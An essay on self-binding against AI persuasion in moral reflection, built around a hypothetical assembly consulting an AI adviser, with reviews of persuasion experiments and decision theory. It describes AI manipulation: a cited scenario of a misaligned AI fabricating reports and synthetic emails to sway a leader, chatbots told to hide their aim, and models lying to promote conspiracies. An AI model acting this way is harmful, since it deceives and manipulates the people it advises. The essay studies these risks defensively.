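# Self-Binding Against Persuasion in AI-Assisted Moral Reflection

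## What self-binding is and why reflection with AI might call for it

Self-binding, which economists and philosophers also call precommitment, means restricting one's future choices because one expects to have worse judgment later. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) gave the example of a traveller who asks for a hotel room without a television because he knows he will want to watch the late film and now wishes he wouldn't. Societies arguably do something similar when they write constitutions that a bare majority cannot change. The idea has recently been applied to people who use AI systems to think about their values. Such a system might argue them into values they would earlier have rejected, and they might be unable to tell whether insight or manipulation had changed their minds.

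Suppose a country convenes an assembly of 200 citizens to decide what its people owe to wild animals. At the first session, nearly all of them agree that nobody should re-engineer wild species so that predators stop killing. The idea strikes them as arrogant, and nobody could undo the result. They then spend a year consulting an AI adviser, a system that people ask about what is right or what to value. It answers thousands of questions. It describes how most young animals die, which few members had ever thought about, and it keeps a record of which examples move which member. By the end of the year, 150 of the 200 want the programme that the assembly had ruled out. They can give reasons that seem good to them. But they would probably feel just as sure if the adviser had persuaded them in a way that had little to do with good reasons, and asking the adviser would not settle whether it had.

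If the members had foreseen this at the first session, they could have required four-fifths of the votes for anything irreversible, and the programme would now be ten votes short. They could have required a second vote five years later, or told a court to block the programme whatever they said afterwards. Any of these measures might have saved them from a terrible mistake, but might equally have stopped them from acting on the most important thing they ever learned.

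### Reflection with AI advisers

AI-assisted reflection is thinking about one's values, alone or as a society, with the help of AI advisers. Some of it is ordinary. The philosopher William MacAskill and his interviewer Robert Wiblin (2026) discussed how useful ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy. MacAskill also argued against trying to make today's best guesses about the good future permanent, because they may contain errors that nobody can yet see. This danger is usually called lock-in, a state in which nobody can change values or institutions for a very long time.

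The worry about lock-in lies behind a more ambitious proposal, the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that once humanity is safe from destroying its own future, we can "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire" before choosing among the futures open to us (quoted by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog in *For A Deep Reflection*). Advocates differ widely on how long this should take. The economist Robin Hanson, who opposes the idea, quoted suggestions ranging from centuries (Ord) through tens of thousands of years to perhaps a million (MacAskill) in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021).

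MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, "viatopia". *Viatopia* (2026), his essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very powerful AI, defines the term as a halfway stage from which a society is heading towards something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. His provisional list of requirements includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, arranging collective debate so that better arguments win over time, and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. The last requirement is already a binding, and it is in tension with keeping options open.

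Powerful AI would presumably do much of the arguing in any such period. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that people should pass most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose own values shift as they reflect. AI-assisted reflection is more modest, since people get advice from AI but make the decisions themselves. Persuasion matters most in this arrangement, because changing people's minds changes what they decide.

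### Ulysses and the parts of a binding

The standard example of self-binding comes from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (trans. A. T. Murray, 1919). The goddess Circe warns Odysseus (Ulysses to the Romans) that his ship must pass the Sirens, whose song beguiles everyone who hears it. Human bones lie heaped around the meadow where they sit. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax before they row past. If he wants to listen, the crew should tie him hand and foot to the mast, and if he begs them to untie him, they should add more rope.

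Ulysses passes the order on. As the ship nears the island, the wind drops, the men take to the oars, and he kneads wax for their ears before they tie him up. The Sirens then address him by name, flatter him, and promise that whoever listens goes home "a wiser man". They tell him they know everything that happens on earth. He longs to hear more and orders the crew to free him. He can signal only with his eyebrows because, as Dickinson College Commentaries points out, his hands are tied. Two of the men get up and tie him tighter. Once the song is out of earshot, the crew take out the wax and untie him.

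Homer's Sirens offer knowledge as well as joy, though retellings often reduce their song to pleasure or lust. The offer of knowledge makes the story fit an AI adviser better than a temptation like smoking, because an assembly that an adviser was leading astray would very likely feel that it was learning.

Every binding has the same parts as the one in the story, and three of them need fixed names. The trigger is the condition under which a binding takes effect. The guardian is the person, body or machine that enforces it against those who made it. Release is the end of the binding, by decision or expiry.

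| Part | Ulysses | The assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Who binds whom | Ulysses binds himself | The members bind their own later votes |
| Earlier judgement | To go to the Sirens is death | Nobody should re-engineer wild species |
| Later judgement | He must go to them | 150 of 200 want the programme |
| Trigger | The ship nears the island | A vote for something irreversible |
| Guardian | The crew, deaf with wax | A court, an official or a machine |
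| Instruction | Meet every plea with more rope | Block the programme unless set conditions hold |
| Release | The song is out of earshot | A date, or a decision by someone with the authority |

In Homer, Ulysses gives no order about when to untie him. The crew do it once the ship has left the Sirens' island behind, a moment nobody could mistake. People who keep consulting an AI adviser have no such clear endpoint, so they need to plan when a self-imposed restriction will end at least as carefully as they plan the restriction itself.

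The philosopher János Kis analysed the model carefully in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), where he defended courts that can strike down laws and asked what makes a binding compatible with governing oneself. In his reconstruction, a person with a plan that unfolds over time foresees that at some point his judgement will cloud or his will fail. He identifies with the decision he makes now and disowns the one he expects to make then, so he authorises a separate agent to block the later decision. Kis distinguishes the capacity for autonomy from its exercise. Submitting to the ropes increases Ulysses' capacity for autonomy, because his lasting, rational self rules his momentary one, but it also puts his exercise of autonomy at risk, because somebody else now controls the ropes. A precise instruction removes that risk as long as the crew merely carry it out, though the legal philosopher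 Jeremy Waldron objects that judges, unlike oarsmen, have to use their own judgement.

Kis then relaxes the model so that it can cover cases like the assembly. The Ulysses version rests on what he calls cognitive asymmetry, a calm mind now and a deranged one later. The assembly's members are not deranged after their year with the adviser, and they may know much more than they did. Kis argues that a binding can rest instead on epistemic asymmetry, which holds when one decision procedure is more likely than its feasible alternatives to produce correct decisions. A group can then commit itself to the better procedure "even if they are rational all the way down". The assembly would need grounds for thinking that, say, voting twice, five years apart, gets things right more often than voting once, but it would not have to predict that its members will become irrational. It cannot use the belief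 that the programme is wrong as grounds, since that is the point in dispute. When Kis argues that an elected parliament decides better than direct popular votes, he relies on evidence about who has the time and the incentive to become informed. A defence of bindings against AI persuasion needs similar evidence about the conditions under which people decide well.

### Where the idea comes from

Seneca mentions drinkers who tell their servants to take them away from the party, and Spinoza compares Ulysses to kings who instruct their judges to ignore any unlawful command from the king himself. Systematic theory came much later, in two unrelated papers from 1956.

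In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Robert Strotz took Ulysses' order to the crew as his epigraph and asked whether a person who makes the best plan for spending over time will stick to it, even if nothing unexpected happens. He generally won't unless he discounts the future at a constant rate, so that each further year of delay shrinks the weight he gives a pleasure by the same factor. With any other pattern of discounting, the relative weight of two future dates shifts as they come closer, and the old plan stops looking best. A person who notices this about himself can either precommit or choose, from the start, a plan he will actually follow.

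The other paper was Schelling's essay on bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled in 1993 its central idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, a general burns the bridges behind his army to influence the enemy. Schelling later turned from conflicts between rivals to conflicts within a person.

Jon Elster brought the strands together in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and extended them to politics. In 2000 he partly withdrew that extension because constitution-makers often want to bind other people. His definition of individual self-binding is strict, as the philosopher Bruno Verbeek reports it in *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007). An agent commits herself when she acts now so that she will have fewer alternatives later than she otherwise would, and when binding herself is easier and less demanding than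 resisting later without it.

### Ropes and wax

Elster's definition concerns limits on what a person can do, not on what she comes to want. Ulysses' ship has both kinds of protection. The rope keeps Ulysses from acting on the desire the song gives him, while the wax keeps the crew from hearing the song and forming that desire.

An assembly could use either. Wax would mean refusing to discuss certain subjects with the adviser, or refusing to hear certain arguments at all. This has a serious drawback, which is illustrated by *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats*, a January 2024 memo by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. The memo imagines people reflecting on their values with the help of a superintelligence that is on their side. They need to consider many new value systems to avoid settling too early, but they also need to avoid traps.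 The memo calls a value system viral for a person if merely considering it leads that person, with a probability above 50%, to adopt it permanently. A value system is bad if it is at most 1% as good as the one the person would reach through a perfect process of reflection. A trap is both viral and bad. To avoid traps without giving up exploration, people would have to tell good ideas from bad and viral ones before considering them, which looks close to impossible. The memo's most developed suggestion is to have AI simulate people considering an argument and flag the argument if it convinces them for bad reasons. This would let some arguments through the wax, so its success would depend heavily on who decides which ones.

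Rope avoids part of the problem because it lets the members listen to anything but stops them from acting on it for a while. However, a person in a real trap will still want the bad thing when the ropes come off. The delay helps only if something during it can change the minds of members who have been persuaded.

### Persuasion and moral learning

Whether the assembly should regret its change of mind depends on how the change came about. Persuasion here means influence that would change a person's view whether or not the new view is better supported. Moral learning is an improvement in a person's values that comes from good reasons or experience. If flattery happens to push a member towards a better view, that is not moral learning, because the improvement did not come from good reasons or experience.

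We can test whether an influence is persuasion by asking whether it would have worked just as well for the opposite conclusion. When the adviser describes how young animals die, the description moves people partly because it is true, and a biologist in the room could have exposed a false one. When it picks the example of a mother and her young for a member who lost a child, that choice would have served almost any cause. A single sentence can both inform and persuade if it states a true fact that is timed and framed for its effect on a particular listener, so nobody can go through the year's transcripts and strike out the persuasion.

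The distinction between counsel and manipulation may be shakier still. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on AI alignment, reviews attempts to define it precisely enough to build into an AI, and finds none that works. One attempt compares what people want with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. This fails because plain true information also changes what people want. An AI with no stake in what its listeners end up believing would be safer but nearly useless, since nobody explains a difficult thing well without caring whether the listener understands. A more promising standard defines counsel as whatever moves a person towards the conclusions she would reach with unlimited time and in good conditions, but the essay objects that nobody knows how to train an AI to aim at that. It tentatively suggests that people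 largely call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they do not. That seems too sceptical about clear cases such as lies, but it may well be right about the assembly's year.

People don't always need to guard against a change they foresee in their values. Verbeek compares Ulysses with Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls "yucky" but has noticed that slightly older boys start to like them. Like Ulysses, Mark expects to want what he now rejects. But he would be foolish to bind himself, because what is good for him will really have changed and he has no reason to distrust his later judgement. At its first session, the assembly cannot know whether its position is like Ulysses' or Mark's.

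Its guardian will face the same uncertainty with someone pleading in front of him. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer the choice is easy, because a goddess has warned of the Sirens and their victims' bones lie in a heap. Schelling's less comfortable example comes from an early film of *Moby Dick*, in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith brings a red-hot iron to the stump of his leg. Ahab knows what an untreated wound would mean, and he begs them in clear terms to stop. They ignore him, and almost everyone agrees that they were right. But Schelling adds that other cases are hard, such as that of anorexic girls who took up vomiting to limit what they ate and can no longer stop. He also says that those who judge such cases are not neutral. He writes about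 people who cannot get out of bed only when he is awake, so the self that would rather sleep "goes unrepresented". Members who draft a binding at the first session are also only one of the two parties to the dispute, because the later selves who may want to undo the binding do not exist yet.

Law and medicine already have devices that such drafters could borrow. A high threshold raises the share of votes a change needs to pass. Delayed ratification makes a decision count only if the voters confirm it again after a set time. An unamendable clause is a constitutional rule that cannot lawfully be amended. Militant democracy restricts parties or people who would use a democracy's freedoms to abolish it. The device closest to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast is the self-binding directive, a document in which a psychiatric patient consents in advance to treatment they expect to refuse when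 ill.

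## How far conversation with AI moves people's views

An assembly needs devices like these only if an adviser can change its members' minds more than people ordinarily change each other's. Experiments with newer models in live conversation suggest that AI can. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found almost no overall difference between AI and human persuaders, but it pooled earlier comparisons.

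### AI against champion debaters

The most demanding comparison of human and AI persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It covers four preregistered experiments, with plans fixed in advance, 6,923 people to persuade and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 15 minutes with a persuader who argued for it, and then rated it again. The persuader was either a human or a leading AI model, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people than the control chat did.

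| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | level with the coached debaters |
| AI without limits | about 13.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, did paid research on them and competed for a £1,000 prize. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average. Among people who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after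 talking to the different groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

These figures count any movement towards the assigned position, so they mix persuasion with whatever people learned from good arguments. The AI probably led because it wrote faster and at greater length, which suggests that persuasion accounted for a large share of the movement. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6). The restriction also cut its checkable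 factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Little can be concluded from that difference, because there were only 13 data points and the researchers did not deliberately vary accuracy. People could also hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

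Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came close to testing directly whether an influence would work just as well for the opposite conclusion. They had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models with permission to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and truth had no consistent advantage on average. However, arguing against the theories produced more of the very large changes of mind, and telling the models to use only accurate information made them far worse at promoting conspiracies. An assembly could give its adviser the same instruction, though it would help less with moral questions, because people can check a claim about how most young animals die but cannot check in the same way whether those deaths oblige them to do anything.

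### Moral judgements, actions and everyday use

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Hong Kong that came closer to testing deeply held values than questions about British policy proposals do. In the experiment, 53 people rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In half of the eight rounds, the chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above the midpoint and for strictness if below. In the other half, a neutral chatbot talked about things like cats and dogs.

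Participants' ratings shifted in the direction the chatbot argued for. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Ratings did not change in the neutral rounds. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

The sample was small and came from a university, with an average age of 23. Each act was described in a single sentence, and the researchers chose acts that people judge to be moderately wrong, which left room for ratings to move either way. A more serious problem is that every push went towards the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled out regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. But no participants discussed the same acts with a chatbot that wasn't trying to change their views, so some of the change may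 have come from thinking about the acts a second time. The result is also weak evidence of a change in values, because a person can become more forgiving of the manager while caring about fairness as much as before.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment with 18 moral dilemmas in which AI advice with reasons moved people's judgements about as much as social pressure from other humans did. Advice without reasons moved them less. This is reassuring because people apparently don't defer to a bare verdict, but it also means that an adviser's influence will tend to feel like their own reasoning.

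Getting people to act is different from changing their views. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested on 14,779 UK adults whether conversation with AI could get people to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. It raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. Attitudes shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An adviser could therefore win votes in the assembly without changing anybody's values, by prompting members who already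 leaned towards the programme to vote for it. A binding that restricted the vote itself would cover this case, but one that took effect only when members' values had shifted would miss it.

In most of these experiments, the AI was instructed to persuade. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use instead in *Who's in Charge?*, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. A second model graded each conversation for its potential to distort the user's value judgements, based on how far the user handed moral questions over to the AI. In a typical severe case, a user repeatedly asks whether a partner's behaviour is acceptable, and the AI calls the partner toxic or manipulative. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was severe. In the moderate and severe cases, nearly all users asked for a verdict, and they rarely pushed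 back.

Sharma and colleagues found potential for distortion of users' value judgements, but no case in which it had actually happened. However, their method could detect distortion only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. It would miss anyone whose values had shifted without their noticing, so the finding is weak evidence that such shifts are rare.

People may push back less against an AI because they see no point in trying to convince a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an AI that some of them believed was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently for this reason. Other researchers have found that persuasion works about equally well whether people think their partner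 is a human or an AI, so this is far from settled.

### What people notice, and what a trigger could use

The equal ratings in Hong Kong are only indirect evidence that people missed the influence, since Teng and colleagues did not ask them whether they had noticed it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did ask, in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and let 2,012 readers choose a book. Among readers using a search engine that ranked the sponsored books higher, 22.4% picked one. Among readers using a chatbot that tried to steer them, the figure was 61.2%, and fewer than one in four of them noticed any steering. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its aim, only about 15% noticed, and the share choosing a sponsored book dropped to 40.7%, still far above the figure for the search engine.

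Choosing a book matters much less than choosing values, and people may be more alert when more is at stake. Still, a binding that takes effect only when members feel manipulated would be unwise, because it would probably stay inactive in the very cases they wrote it for.

A trigger might instead use facts about the adviser. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a campaign's chatbot about a policy. Without a label, the chatbot moved participants' views by 12.6 points. A prominent notice that they were dealing with AI made no difference (13.1 points), unsurprisingly, since nearly everyone already knew. Showing participants the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its purpose, cut the shift to 6.3 points. A general warning can work about as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy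 intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. This warning reduced the change in their views by 48%.

About half of the effect remained even among people who had read what the chatbot was trying to do. Neither experiment tested whether forewarning also makes people less receptive to good arguments, which would harm moral reflection. Disclosing an adviser's instructions also wouldn't reveal a slant that it had picked up in training without anyone intending it. A vote for something irreversible, which the assembly could have chosen as its trigger, avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on the members' feelings or the adviser's honesty.

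The number of people an adviser reaches matters as much as its effect on each of them. The canvassers who competed against AI on policy had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Sharma and colleagues assume that a large chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, or 10,000 roughly every nine seconds. Very few models handle all these conversations, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, accounted for about 60% of the conversations in their sample. If a model like that leaned slightly towards intervening in nature, it could do so with everyone who asked. The result would be correlated persuasion, influence that moves many people the same way at once, so that their errors no longer cancel out when they vote.

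### Whether far stronger persuasion is likely

"Superhuman persuasion" can mean that AI persuades better than the best humans. This has been measured in text conversations about policy, where AI outperformed the coached debaters by about four points. The phrase can also mean that an AI could talk most people out of their deepest convictions. Nobody has measured such an effect, and opinions differ on whether to expect it.

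One reason to expect larger effects outside experiments is that experiments do not change most of a person's surroundings. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on AI risk, describes a fictional political leader whose AI wants to sideline a trusted human adviser. Over a month, the leader hears complaints from a chief of staff, reads a think-tank report that the AI has fabricated, and receives many emails from constituents, some of them synthetic. When the leader asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. No single conversation has to be very persuasive for this to work. Members of an assembly who got most of their information from one adviser for a year would be closer to the leader's situation than to that of someone having a 14-minute chat with a stranger.

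Developers could also make models more persuasive without waiting for the next generation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, compared how persuasive models were on 707 political issues. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but further training on examples of persuasive conversations made a bigger difference.

The AI's lead over the debaters, however, seems to come from making more claims, which probably has diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI about four points. If each further tripling brought a similar gain, the next four points would take more than 100 claims in a conversation, and people can read only so fast. The AI's advantage also doesn't appear to depend on tailoring its arguments to each person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that tailoring mattered less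 than the model's size, its training or a simple instruction to argue with information. This is only mildly reassuring, because a year of private conversations would presumably give an adviser much more to tailor with.

People also seem to defend what they care about. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots appealed to people's values to argue for raising or lowering defence spending. Moderates often changed their views, while people with strong views tended to resist and sometimes became more entrenched. Members who thought it arrogant to re-engineer wild species might also resist or become more entrenched, at least at first.

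There is little sign of the stronger kind outside the laboratory either. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, yet there is no evidence of persuasion on the scale the experiments would suggest. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence. Both are writing about mass politics, where the main obstacle is getting people's attention. Members of an assembly who had chosen to consult an adviser would already be paying attention, so that obstacle would not apply to them.

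The same difference complicates the best evidence against large effects from hidden persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force its users into such conversations. The assembly's members would choose to have long conversations about wild animals, though perhaps with an adviser whose aim they did not know. Among 200 people, Kalla's two figures would correspond to about 2 and about 42 changed votes. The programme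 was ten votes short under a four-fifths rule, so whether a year with an adviser could change the result depends on which figure its effect is closer to.

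## When it is rational to bind your later judgement

Even if the members of the assembly expected the larger of Kalla's two effects, they might still do best not to bind their later judgement, and instead to listen to everything and vote at the end of the year. The best argument for this comes from decision theory. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

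### Why free information should not hurt

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out the proof. Someone can choose among several acts now, or run an experiment without giving anything up and choose afterwards. If she chooses now, the best she can do is pick the act with the highest average value across the experiment's possible results, whereas waiting lets her pick a different act for each result. Waiting cannot be worse, because she could ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. It is better if some possible result would change her choice.

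Suppose the members think the wildlife programme is as likely to be good as bad. A good programme would gain 1 unit of value and a bad one would lose 3, partly because nobody could undo it. Approving it now has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so they should reject it and get 0. With a free and perfectly reliable inquiry, they would approve only a good programme, and their expected value would rise to 0.5. Even a poor inquiry could not lower their expected value below 0, since they could reject the programme whatever the result. Binding their later judgement would only remove options that they would have used well.

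As Skyrms points out, the proof assumes that the person is certain beforehand that she will reason correctly afterwards. In his counterexample, the villain Khan is about to put a worm into a prisoner's brain that will make her update her beliefs as if the experiment had shown the opposite of its actual result, so she would do better to decide before looking. The proof also assumes that the experiment doesn't alter the thing it tests. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. An AI adviser could violate the first assumption by leaving members surer than the evidence warrants, and the second by changing what they want while they are trying to find out what is worth wanting.

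Some philosophers doubt the theorem even when nobody is manipulating anyone. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that gathering information before you decide is rational only when it makes your act depend on the answer to a question. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, on plausible theories of decision, the theorem does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs or desires, which probably includes most people who are still working out what they value. But persuasion is the more serious problem for the assembly, because it could make members approve something they would have been right to reject.

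### Trusting a later opinion

Skyrms shows that the theorem does not depend on how people learn. They might change their minds by thinking hard about a question, without observing anything new. But they have to trust the change in advance. If they suppose that they will later be 80% sure of a claim, they must be 80% sure of it under that supposition.

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed this trust as a general requirement of rationality, which he called the reflection principle. He defended it against critics in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995). He imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain at six in the evening. Under the rules in his own manual, the forecaster will put the chance below 20% by morning, whatever data come in overnight. His evening forecast is clearly flawed. In general, a person's current opinion should lie within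 the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. If she has exact probabilities, her current one should equal the average of the ones she expects.

If this principle had no exceptions, a member who was sure the adviser would convince her would already have to be convinced, and she would have nothing to bind herself against. Ulysses seems to be an exception, since he believes that steering towards the Sirens would be a disaster but expects to believe the opposite when he hears them. Van Fraassen replies with the story of a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that she will have this deficiency for the next five years. Asked what she will believe by then, she should answer that, now that she knows about the deficiency, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons. If the deficiency is too strong for that, what she says in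 five years will not be her considered opinion, and the principle does not apply to it, just as it does not apply to a time when she expects to be dead.

Neither answer fits the assembly well. Taking care helps, but in the experiments on forewarning, about half of the AI's effect remained. And the 150 members who come to want the programme can give reasons for it and answer objections, so it would be strange to tell them they have no opinion of their own.

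Other philosophers prefer to qualify the principle. Richard Jeffrey restricted it to changes of mind that the person regards as reasonable. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) offers a graded version, in which a person takes the confidence she expects to have and subtracts the amount by which she expects it to exceed what her evidence will support. In one of the paper's examples, which comes from Patrick Maher, a magician called Persi is 90% likely to know how a fair coin landed, and can convince anybody that he does. If he reports heads, his listener will be certain of heads. Beforehand, on the supposition that Persi will convince her of heads, she should be only 95% sure of it, which is 90% for the chance that he knows plus 5% for the chance that he is guessing and happens to be right.

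The same calculation works for the assembly. Suppose the members start out 50% confident that the programme is good, and the adviser would convince them that it is good with a probability of 0.9 if it is and 0.6 if it is not. The overall chance that they end up convinced is 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75, and in 0.45 of that 0.75 the programme is good, so being convinced should raise their confidence only to 60%. Approval makes sense only above 75%, because a bad programme loses three times what a good one gains. If the members end up feeling 95% sure, they would vote for the programme, although by their own earlier reckoning they should be 60% sure and vote against it.

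Members need a binding only if they expect to forget this at the final vote or fail to correct for it.

### What a binding is worth

These numbers can be turned into a general model. Let g be the probability that a proposed change of values is good. People adopt good changes at a rate aG and bad ones at a rate aB, a good change gains G, and a bad one loses L. Without a binding, the expected value is

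g·aG·G − (1 − g)·aB·L

A binding lets through a share sG of the good changes that people would have adopted, and a share sB of the bad ones. The expected value then becomes

g·aG·sG·G − (1 − g)·aB·sB·L

With g = 0.5, aG = 0.9, aB = 0.6, G = 1 and L = 3, the unbound value is 0.45 − 0.90 = −0.45. The perfect reasoner in Good's theorem would avoid this loss, because she would discount her own conviction, reject the programme and get 0. A binding that lets through half of the good changes and a fifth of the bad ones (sG = 0.5, sB = 0.2) raises the value to 0.225 − 0.18 = +0.045, slightly better than the 0 from a complete ban.

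If a binding blocks good and bad changes equally, so that sG = sB, it multiplies the unbound value by the share of changes it lets through. The best share is then zero (a total ban) when the unbound value is negative, and one (no binding) when it is positive. Making every change somewhat harder is therefore never the best policy. A partial binding is worth having only if it blocks bad changes more than good ones. In this example, it must let through good changes at more than twice the rate of bad ones, because the expected harm (0.90) is twice the expected benefit (0.45). The margin is thin, since the binding's value would drop to zero if it let through a quarter of the bad changes instead of a fifth.

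The answer also depends heavily on g. The table keeps all the other numbers the same.

| Chance that the change is good (g) | No binding | Partial binding | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.99 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.09 | +0.21 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +0.36 | +0.29 | 0 |

The partial binding is the best of the three when g is between about 0.44 and 0.76. Two members could agree about how persuasive the adviser is and still disagree about whether to bind, because one thinks that changes of this kind usually turn out well. There is little data to settle the disagreement, since experiments measure how far people's views move but not whether the new views are better. The formula also doesn't specify whether the earlier or the later members should decide what counts as a gain.

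A binding can block bad changes of judgement and allow good ones only if some sign distinguishes them. Briggs describes a version of the Persi case in which Persi talks faster when he is guessing. His listener would believe him anyway, but a guardian with orders to disregard fast reports would block every guess and let through everything Persi knows. A delay similarly separates good changes from bad ones only if bad arguments lose their effect faster than good ones do.

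### Commitment and flexibility

Economists have studied the same trade-off for people who expect both temptation and new information. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a person who divides her money between spending now (c) and spending later (k). Before choosing, she learns how urgent her present needs are (θ). Her earlier self wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are the values of present and later spending. Her later self maximises θU(c) + βW(k), where β is below 1, so she gives the future too little weight.

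If she expected no temptation, she should keep every option open, and if she expected no news, she should fix the whole plan in advance. The difficulty is that she expects both, and only she will know how urgent her needs are. If outsiders could verify the urgency, a contract could prescribe the right amount of spending for each level of need. Since they can't, any freedom that lets her respond to a real need also lets her overspend.

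Amador and colleagues find that the best rule always treats alike everyone whose need is above some level. Left to themselves, people with the most urgent needs would spend more than the earlier self would want at any level of need, so giving them flexibility gains nothing. Under certain conditions, the best rule is a minimum savings requirement, with complete freedom above the minimum. The same reasoning can justify spending caps in a constitution, if citizens value public spending but every government values it more than they do.

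A similar rule has some appeal here, because outsiders cannot verify whether the assembly has learned something either. The rule would allow wide freedom to revise values but firmly limit the most drastic actions. That limit would protect against an adviser who pushed the assembly towards re-engineering nature, but not against one who pushed it towards ignoring suffering that people ought to relieve. The saver does not face this problem, because she knows which way temptation will push her.

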